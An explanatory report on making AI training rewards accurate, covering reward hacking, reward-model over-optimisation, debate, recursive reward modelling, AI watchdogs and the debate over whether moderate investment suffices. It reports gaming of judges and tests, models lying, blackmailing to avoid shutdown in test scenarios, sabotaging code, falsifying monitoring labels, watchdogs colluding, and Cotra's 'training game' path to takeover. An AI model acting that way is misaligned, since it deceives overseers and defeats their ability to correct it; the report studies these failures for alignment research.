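# Task Decomposition, Recursive Reward Modelling and AI Debate as Ways to Make AI Training Rewards Accurate

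## How reward trains an AI model and what makes a reward accurate

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it in the later stages of training. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and has usually learned the question-and-answer format from worked examples. Reinforcement learning shapes which of many possible answers the model gives. The scores therefore strongly influence how the finished model behaves, and if a model can score highly by misleading the evaluator, training will teach it to mislead. Researchers have proposed several ways to help evaluators score better, but disagree about how much investment these methods would need before they worked on very capable systems.

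Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so the policy is simply the model, seen as a rule for producing responses. The reward is a number attached to each response. Training usually looks for the policy π that maximises

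E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, r(x, y) is the reward and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from π₀, the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest when the policy often writes things that π₀ would almost never have written. Developers include it because the starting model has many abilities worth keeping, and because the reward only approximates what they want.

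*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. In a training step, the model answers the same prompt several times and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then measures how far each reward lies from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in four earns 1 and the other three earn 0. The successful answer scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, and the update makes the first more likely and the rest less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the update is zero. The calculation doesn't depend on why an answer earned its reward, so it reinforces a wrong answer that happened to pass as strongly as a correct one.

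### Where the reward comes from

Developers take rewards from three sources: human preferences, AI judges and automatic checks.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses and picking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

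P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a person prefers response A to response B. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model then scores responses during reinforcement learning without human input. Lambert reports that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose training method it followed for ChatGPT.

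Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of a human to rate responses. The AI judge may pick between two responses, grade one response directly, or mark it against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. RLAIF is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of one AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. An AI judge is therefore consistent, including in the mistakes it makes.

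A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares a final answer with a known solution, runs code against tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and coding came from training with these rewards. Lambert notes that many developers dropped the drift penalty in this kind of training because the reward seemed harder to game.

Many tasks have no such program. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, call these tasks fuzzy and give writing quality and open-ended research as examples. Even coding is partly fuzzy, since users want code that other people can maintain as well as code that passes tests. The reward for fuzzy work has to come from human preferences or AI judges. Long agent runs make it harder to rely on people, because a single attempt can now run to millions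 of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which nobody can read quickly enough to supply a reward during training. Human judgement can still shape the reward through a reward model or through the rules that an AI judge follows. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training their successors, with people designing the procedure and auditing the results.

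### Random and exploitable error

The judge is the person or model whose verdict sets the reward. A judge can err by rewarding a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or by withholding reward from a right one (a false rejection).

Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, and a model solves 20% of its problems. Out of 100 attempts, the 20 right ones earn the reward, and so do 8 of the 80 wrong ones. About 29% of the rewarded answers (8 of 28) are therefore wrong, and an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.28.

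The damage depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. If its mistakes are random, they are unrelated to anything in the answer, so the model cannot learn to exploit them. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 on average, so training still favours solving the problem. But suppose the accepted wrong answers share a feature, such as a confident opening phrase that this judge always accepts. An answer with the phrase then earns 1 whether or not it is right, more than three times what an attempt to solve the problem without it earns, so the training step described above will strongly favour the phrase. Once the model opens every answer that way, the judge accepts all of them, and its false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 100% even though the judge has not changed.

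If a judge instead rejects one right answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.18. That slows learning, but every rewarded answer is right and no trick can get more reward than a correct solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) draws the same contrast: false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. A model can find a trick without seeing how the judge works because, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out, repeated reward gives it enough feedback.

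Reward hacking is when a model earns high reward through errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. This habit may also spread into wider misbehaviour. In this report, reinforcement is accurate if deceiving or manipulating the judge does not earn more reward than doing the task well, which is a stricter standard than a low error rate.

Rad and colleagues studied how a judge's random errors affect training with GRPO. They summarise a judge by J, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their mathematical model, wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, and noise affects only how long that takes. When J is zero, the AI learns nothing, and when J is below zero, wrong answers take over. They found the same boundary in experiments on Python programming with artificial noise added to the reward. Both judges in the example above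 have a J of 0.9, so J alone is not enough to tell the harmless one from the dangerous one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a checker's errors follow a pattern. They trained two small language models on sums with decimals. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then introduced faults into the checker. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting every correct answer written in English had a similar effect. One model switched to Chinese, the other found a way around the language detector, and both then learned arithmetic. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stalled at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented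 output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

They attribute the difference to how often the model already produces the triggering behaviour and whether that behaviour tends to go with right or wrong answers. A model can do arithmetic correctly after a polite opening, but not while pretending to run code. Triggers that were both rare and associated with wrong answers faded before they did any harm. A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how good the trained model would be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse model.

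These faults were planted in a toy task, but judges in actual use have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judging the same set wrongly accepted 33.6%. Some AI judges approved a response that contained only a colon. In one training run against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:".

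Automatic checks can also give inaccurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the software tasks sampled, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. A proof checker confirms only that a formal statement has been proved, and that statement may differ from the problem someone meant to pose.

Random error can still do harm. When training has a fixed length and a drift penalty, the survey reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Some false acceptances, however, do little harm because the model never learns to exploit them. In one experiment, incomplete code tests inflated the training reward for 800 steps but did not change performance on other problems. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few used models above 32 billion parameters.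 But a trick can raise the reward only if the model is able to perform it, which suggests that a judge good enough for the current policy may not be good enough for a stronger one.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this problem. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

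The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling (generate n responses, keep the one the proxy scores highest): R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the early gain and β the later damage. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising further makes the responses worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak score. In their reinforcement learning runs, the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift.

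Simple noise in the proxy does not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved, independent noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising. Because it fell, either the noise was of a different kind or the proxy had errors that optimisation could exploit.

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted drift. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the number of comparisons by only about 41%. If that holds beyond their set-up, which again used a large reward model in place of people, improving the judgements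 looks like a more attractive way to support heavy optimisation than collecting more of them.

A developer can stop training at the peak only by knowing where it is, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer without true answers cannot tell.

### Testing oversight when the tester knows the answers

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising a more capable AI system with a weaker evaluator. Testing these methods is difficult because testers cannot tell whether the oversight worked unless they know whether the system's answers are right. They therefore usually choose a task for which they have the answers and hide those answers from the evaluator.

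Sandwiching is the best-known experimental design. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues turned it into a framework for experiments in 2022. It uses a model that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and researchers then compare their answers with the experts' answers, which the non-experts never see. Many later experiments replace the non-experts with a weaker AI judge and the experts with an answer key.

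Researchers often report the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is performance under weak supervision alone, and the ceiling is performance under supervision with the true answers. A value of 0 means the method did no better than the baseline, and a value of 1 means it matched the ceiling. In a mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.63% when a weaker AI judge supplied the reward, 77.30% when the answer key did, and 74.74% when the same judge was also given a critic's arguments against each solution. Adding the critic therefore recovered 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, or about 45%. When the gap is narrow, a sizeable percentage can represent a small improvement, so it helps to report the raw figures too. Results from such tests may also not carry over to real use,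 because tasks with an answer key are the ones that least need this kind of oversight.

Four kinds of method aim to make the reward more accurate. Task decomposition splits a question into parts small enough for a person, or a model the person trusts, to check. Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants, including critics that point out flaws, to help people evaluate the next AI system. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, so that each gains by exposing the other's errors. Methods based on internal states use a small classifier called a probe to read properties such as truthfulness from the numbers a model computes while producing a response.

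## The case that moderate investment could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, asks in his 2023 essay "Success without dignity" whether people could avoid an AI takeover even if they prepared for it badly. Even assuming that the research fields concerned with catastrophic AI risk barely grow and that nobody has a surprising insight, he gives success a better than 10% chance. One of his reasons is that accurate reinforcement might require fairly little investment.

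### What Karnofsky claims

Karnofsky considers a language model that goes through reinforcement learning with human referees. He thinks danger is likely by default but not assured, and depends partly on how accurate the reinforcement is. The more a model can raise its score by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors, the greater the danger. The remedies he names are task decomposition, recursive reward modelling, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and having AIs debate or supervise other AIs. He concludes that "relatively moderate investments here could imaginably lead to highly accurate reinforcement."

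"Could imaginably" is a weak claim, which someone could accept while thinking success unlikely, and Karnofsky doesn't quantify "moderate". He also takes seriously three objections to his wider picture: AI may become too capable for its supervisors to oversee before they have trustworthy systems to help them, human-level ability may bring ambitious and unwanted aims, and a few misaligned AIs may be able to cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22%. His optimism is therefore compatible with a high risk of failure, and an experiment in which one of the methods fails doesn't refute him. It is more useful to ask how likely the methods are to work and how much investment they would need.

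He expects companies to pay for them for reasons unrelated to extinction. When he discusses a related measure, searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, he suggests that companies may want strong guarantees against behaviour that gets them sued. His earlier essay *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) describes an AI programmer that corrupts its development environment so that its code seems to perform better than it does. Customers would object to that whatever they thought about extinction. Companies have less commercial reason, though, to prevent deception that customers never discover.

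In 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky said he still felt "pretty good" about the 2023 essay. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, reports him as saying that a company can get very big safety benefits for a very small "tax", meaning the extra cost of safety measures. If the measures are that cheap, competitors may copy them.

### The conditions he attaches

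Karnofsky's hopes apply mainly to systems that are "human-level-ish", which roughly match human abilities but have different strengths and weaknesses. He doesn't claim that the same methods would work on systems far beyond that level. He expects the human-level-ish systems to help with those. In the 80,000 Hours interview he argued that a few months of their work, done at high speed by very many copies, could amount to far more alignment research than people have ever done. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

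His argument also needs models to generalise as intended, carrying the right lesson from training into new situations. He thinks a model that has read a great deal of human writing may already have both the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for and the concept of fooling the supervisor. Acting on either can earn reward, so training might strengthen either. Karnofsky suggests that even a basic audit regime would make fooling the supervisor hard, especially for a system no more capable than a person. Training would then favour the honest policy, and a small amount of reinforcement learning could be enough to establish it.

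Accurate rewards alone would not remove all of the risk. In the 2022 essay, Karnofsky writes that perfectly accurate reinforcement could in theory stop training from rewarding undetected manipulation. It would not guarantee that a model behaves safely after deployment, when it may have chances to gain power that it never had in training.

Training also leaves less room for deception when a supervisor approves each step of a model's work than when the supervisor judges only the outcome of a long task. When Karnofsky wrote in 2023, the most capable models had gone through very little reinforcement learning, and he guessed that the situation would get worse. Companies have since greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning. By 2025 he thought they had got further than he expected with short tasks whose results are easy to verify, and had relied less on open-ended goals such as making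 money by any means. He expected the tasks to get longer.

In the same interview he accepted that models were reward hacking, sometimes by disguising failed code as a success. He blamed training that rewards whatever gets scored as successful. Reinforcement was therefore still not highly accurate in 2025, even in programming, where work is easier to check than in most fields. He remained optimistic partly because he thought that a model which learns to fake results on short tasks has not necessarily learned to seek power.

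### AI watchdogs

Karnofsky's most specific proposal in 2023 is to train "AI watchdogs". A watchdog examines another AI and makes the best argument it can that the AI is dangerous, or that some measure would make it less dangerous. It may cite the other AI's internal state as well as its outputs. Human judges and auditors assess the arguments and investigate a random sample in much greater depth ("randomized deep dives"). Training penalises watchdogs for spurious arguments and rewards them for important, correct ones. Karnofsky says there are "tons of reasons this might not work", but that nobody should be shocked if it worked very well.

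He is hopeful mainly because a watchdog doesn't have to be superhuman. It has much the same abilities as the system it examines, and that may be enough for it to notice an opportunity for deception that people would miss.

The 2022 essay suggests what a deep dive might involve. A company could take code that its normal process had passed as safe and examine it with 100 times the usual effort. It could also re-examine work from early in training, using AI assistants that did not exist at the time. Spending 100 times the usual effort on one output in a thousand would raise the company's evaluation costs by about 10%, and doing so for one in a hundred would double them.

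Audits this rare would do little to deter cheating by themselves. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, while a faked result earns 1 unless the judge detects it. If the judge detects one fake in ten, the penalty for a detected fake has to exceed 7 for honesty to earn more on average. If only audits detect fakes, and they cover one output in a thousand, the penalty has to be about 800. Karnofsky suggests extra-large penalties for misbehaviour that is hard to detect, but with penalties of this size, wrongly penalising an honest attempt would do a lot of harm. The watchdogs offer a way around this because they can examine every output. The audits keep them accurate, provided that what the watchdogs learn from audited cases carries over to the rest.

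Karnofsky thinks a company should rethink its methods if an audit finds a serious problem. Simply penalising the behaviour might only teach the model to hide it better.

He also discusses how the scheme could fail. If a watchdog accuses a model of deception, a person still has to decide whether the accusation is right, and may be unable to follow the dispute. Watchdogs might also collude with the systems they examine, keeping quiet in the hope that more powerful AIs will reward them later. To counter this, he would vary the watchdogs' size, their access to internal states, and whether they are penalised more heavily for false alarms or for missed problems. In 2022 he called it a major open question whether advanced collusion would defeat such checks.

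The 2023 essay concedes in a footnote that debates would probably become harder for people to judge as AI systems advance. It adds that more advanced systems may notice when they are being tested, and may learn to manipulate their own internal states if training rewards them for what those states show. The watchdogs are therefore meant for human-level-ish AI, and Karnofsky's argument depends on that stage lasting long enough to be useful.

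### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike gave a more detailed argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He claims that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If that is right, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI whose work they check, and recursive reward modelling can supply good rewards for harder and harder tasks. Leike doesn't expect this to work indefinitely, but he thinks it only has to go far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

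Leike's claim that work is easier to evaluate than to produce has a formal version in computer science. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for many problems a solution is quick to check but not quick to find. Leike also gives everyday examples, including that smartphones are much easier to compare than to build and that managers can assess employees' work in far less time than it takes to do.

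His most relevant example is academic peer review, since he wants to automate research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because reviewers can overrate the same kind of bad paper, and a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses they share.

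Leike lists exceptions himself. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't easily check what is in them, so the market is often full of poor products. Code that might be malicious can be hard to evaluate because the reviewer can't run it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also warns that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. This last exception could matter a great deal, since a judge's error rate can rise as the model learns what the judge will accept.

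Leike proposes discarding work that people can't rigorously evaluate. If an assistant pointed out that a piece of code depends on an unsupported claim, for example, the developers would reject the code even if the claim happened to be true. This rule allows more false rejections in order to avoid false acceptances, which is usually a good tradeoff during training. But developers also lose good work that the model could have done. Leike thinks this loss would matter less for an AI used only for alignment research than for a commercial product.

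He was also encouraged by how little human feedback early preference training had needed. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and people liked its answers as much as they would have liked those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per comparison, the comparisons would cost $50,000 to $500,000. This shows that a moderate investment can change a model's behaviour a great deal when people can judge the answers, but it isn't evidence about answers they can't judge. Leike expected models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point.

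Leike relies less than Karnofsky on models generalising well. He wants developers to keep evaluating systems after deployment, so that a highly capable AI always has some chance of being checked. Otherwise, he argues, developers couldn't tell that a model had stopped generalising well until it might be too late.

### What had changed by 2026

By January 2026 Leike worked at Anthropic and had become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he recalls that several models from early 2025 worried him. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the heavily trained models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He feared that more reinforcement learning would make this worse.

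Anthropic's measurements improved instead. Its researchers have one AI put the model being tested into tempting situations and a separate AI judge how the model behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. To reduce agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as the blackmail, Anthropic used some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. Leike says the rate then fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there. He says the most important lesson is that such simple interventions were effective.

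Later work at Anthropic partly supports him. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude trained other models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and found a fix for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. But in July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented cases of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. A near-zero rate in one set of scenarios evidently doesn't rule out similar behaviour in others. The measurements also depend on an AI judge, and Leike calls them "very imperfect".

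These results are stronger evidence about correcting bad behaviour that people can recognise than about rewarding work they can't assess. Leike calls current alignment "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce, and he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

Jan Leike thinks developers can succeed without solving the harder problem of aligning superintelligent AI themselves. In his view, they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. He has had this goal for some time. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the OpenAI team that he and Ilya Sutskever set up to build such a model and use it to align superintelligent AI. Because the developers are experts in alignment research, Leike expects them to understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing. He argues that if people could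 in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, this system could too.

AI already does much of the routine research work. Leike reports that Claude writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of its transcripts. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. However, progress on that problem is easy to score, unlike the choice of which problems to work on. Leike's 2022 plan also allowed for the automated researcher to be a narrow system with little agency and no internet connection, but he now expects it to emerge gradually from general-purpose models.

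Another objection, from a reader's comment on Leike's 2026 post, is that many copies of one model, or of a few similar ones, may make the same subtle mistakes and fail to notice them in each other's work. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes.

### The argument as premises

Karnofsky's and Leike's arguments differ in detail, but they can be combined into six premises. The first four are about whether the reward will be accurate:

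1. **People with AI help can evaluate important work more easily than a similarly capable AI can produce it.** Experiments with task decomposition and AI critics test this.
2. **The methods still give accurate rewards when a model trains against them.** The theory of debate, experiments with judges, and training runs that use debate or probes all bear on this.
3. **The methods keep working until AI is roughly as capable as human experts.** The best available evidence is how they perform as the gap between the judge and the model widens.
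4. **The cost is moderate, and companies have enough commercial reason to pay it.** Prices, computing budgets and the companies' record so far are the relevant evidence.

The other two are about what an accurate reward would achieve:

5. **A model trained with accurate rewards will behave as intended in new situations.** Studies of how trained behaviour generalises test this.
6. **Trustworthy human-level AI can do enough research, soon enough, to make more capable systems safe.** Experiments on reward accuracy can't settle this, although they can show whether people would be able to check the research.

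Strength in one premise can sometimes compensate for weakness in another. If models readily learn to do what their supervisors hope for, developers can tolerate some errors in the reward. Otherwise, they will need more accurate rewards and more checking after deployment, which may require more than moderate investment.

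## The case that moderate investment would not be enough

The people who doubt that moderate investment would be enough include many who work on these methods. Geoffrey Irving co-invented AI debate, and Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses. They and other critics make three independent arguments: that the methods will fail once a strong enough model trains against them, that people can't check whether rewards are accurate on the work that matters most, and that even accurate rewards may produce a model with the wrong goals.

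### Strong models may break methods that lack guarantees

Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to align superintelligent AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that a Go program trained against a single opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. He says his own game has got worse in the same way after too many matches against weak amateurs. A model can similarly learn to exploit a fixed judge, as happened when Gao and colleagues used proxy reward models as judges.

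Task decomposition, AI critics and debate try to give the judge AI assistants that improve along with the model, and the Go example is weaker evidence about a judge with such assistants. Irving objects that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any version of these methods now in use would keep working at scale.

One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right. The honest debater could only say that the argument was probably wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Barnes had already found and fixed several other weaknesses in the rules,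 but she could not fix this one. Irving thinks the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, including amplification.

He also doubts that today's experiments can show how debate would work between superintelligent systems. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but current models become less accurate within a few turns of reasoning back and forth. So a good result may be partly due to debaters being too weak to exploit the judge.

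The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out a different approach in its May 2025 research agenda. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training method will produce a system with some specified property if it has enough good data, training time and model capacity. It accepts that the theory is currently discouraging, because obfuscated arguments lead theorists to expect that debate won't converge to honesty. Even if someone solves that problem, a small error rate will remain. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but a capable model might choose where to make them. At an error rate of 0.1%, a system that answers a million questions gets a thousand wrong. Those errors might do little harm if they were scattered over ordinary questions, but a model with harmful goals would make them on the questions where they mattered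 most.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, holds proposals to a similarly demanding standard by treating alignment as a worst-case problem. After proposing a method, he looks for a plausible story in which it fails, and if he finds one, he changes the method instead of hoping the story is unlikely. This can expose a bad method before anyone has built a model able to break it, but it will also reject some methods that would have worked in practice.

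The critics want a much larger research effort. UK AISI's team thought the problems it could already state would keep ten times as many alignment theorists busy. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It has since received a $108 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). If its early work succeeds, it hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million.

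However, money may not be the main constraint. Resolution says it is pursuing several lines of attack because it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed. Karnofsky wanted his argument to hold even if nobody had a surprising insight. If the methods need a theoretical result that nobody has found, a moderate budget won't be enough, and a large one might not be either.

Proponents reply that developers don't need guarantees if they can learn from their failures. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that safeguards can evolve along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks developers can fail many times and still be fine. He reasons that progress has been very smooth and that no new model will suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at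 the nonprofit Redwood Research, says that basic scalable oversight has worked better than he expected, although people have put less effort into developing it than he had hoped.

Irving concedes that the companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring could work. Greenblatt expects a lot to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. The two sides are closer than they first appear, and much of their disagreement is about how long developers will have to learn from systems of roughly human ability. In Irving's single most likely scenario, superintelligence arrives within two to three years, which would leave little time for trial and error.

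### People may not know when the reward is wrong

Leike and Karnofsky both want to hand much of alignment research to AI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticises this idea in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't do it, and can't get the client to understand why. Wentworth thinks this usually happens when people delegate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. The expert may misunderstand what the client needs, or deliver something that looks right but conceals the problems. In either case, the client doesn't know anything has gone wrong.

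In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth compares alignment research done by AI to most of the goods in his house, which he thinks are bad in ways buyers don't notice. He sees the delegator's incompetence as a major bottleneck, because people don't fully understand what they want or what they should pay attention to. If he's right, a more capable assistant won't necessarily help.

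Training on reward makes this worse. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an early version of Leike's plan, objected that if training favours alignment strategies that look promising to a human reviewer, it also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI says in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that existing methods are inadequate for scalable oversight even ignoring deception.

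Irving suggests that reviewers might share a bias, such as people's love of being optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. He describes debate and amplification as shortcuts for a much larger evaluation, in which people would examine every branch of a question. If those people are biased, the full evaluation could reach the wrong answer, and a debate that perfectly reproduced its conclusion would then be wrong too. Karnofsky's "deep dives" have the same limitation, because the extra effort will reveal mistakes that reviewers missed in a hurry but not mistakes that they would miss however long they looked.

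In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger bases the argument on feedback. When a person can read a transcript and see that a model misbehaved, developers can change the training and check whether the change worked. Anthropic reduced blackmail in its test scenarios this way. If a system's work is too complex for people to follow, or its faults are too subtle for them to notice, developers have to get the training right without being able to check whether they have succeeded.

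Like Leike, Hubinger thinks people can still understand what current models do. People need AI help with long transcripts mainly because of their length. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to remove misbehaviour they can easily detect, which would put alignment at the steam-engine end. But he thinks alignment could still turn out to be as hard as Apollo, and that the good results so far are little evidence against this because they come from the easy part of the problem. A problem as hard as Apollo would probably need more than moderate investment.

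Proponents answer that people constantly rely on work by doctors, engineers and accountants that they couldn't have done themselves, and often have good reason to trust it. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, extends his claim about evaluation to alignment research. Christiano, despite his high standards for methods, also thinks checking work is generally easy. Wentworth accepts that if Christiano were right about this, delegating alignment research to AI would make "total sense". Their disagreement is therefore largely empirical, but the cases that would settle it are the ones where people find it hardest to tell who is right.

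Another reply is that this difficulty isn't unique to alignment. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that companies will also struggle to evaluate AI's work in other sciences and in research on making AI more capable. They therefore have commercial reasons to solve the problem, and AI progress may slow if they don't. But he finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may matter less and the solutions may come too late.

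Hubinger suggests practising on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers know what is wrong with these models, so they can measure whether a training method fixes it, and then use the method where they can't check the result. But a planted fault may be easier to correct than one that arises by itself.

### An accurate reward may still teach the wrong goal

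Ajeya Cotra describes a different problem in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on many kinds of task, until it can do scientific research by itself. By then, Alex understands that it is a model in training and knows a lot about the people who score it. The company develops Alex as fast as it can and takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

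On most tasks, Alex gets the most reward by doing good work. But sometimes it knows that its evaluators are wrong, and it gets more reward by agreeing with them. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, it would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. She calls the highest-scoring strategy "playing the training game", which means working out what will score well and doing that, whether or not people want it.

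Suppose playing the training game and being honest earn the same reward on 999 tasks out of 1,000, but on the remaining task the judge mistakenly gives honesty 0 and playing the training game 1. Playing the training game then earns 0.001 more per task on average. This advantage is tiny, but nothing in training favours honesty enough to offset it. If the developers correct the judge's mistake, the two strategies tie. Cotra's point is that accurate reinforcement can guarantee only this tie, not an advantage for honesty.

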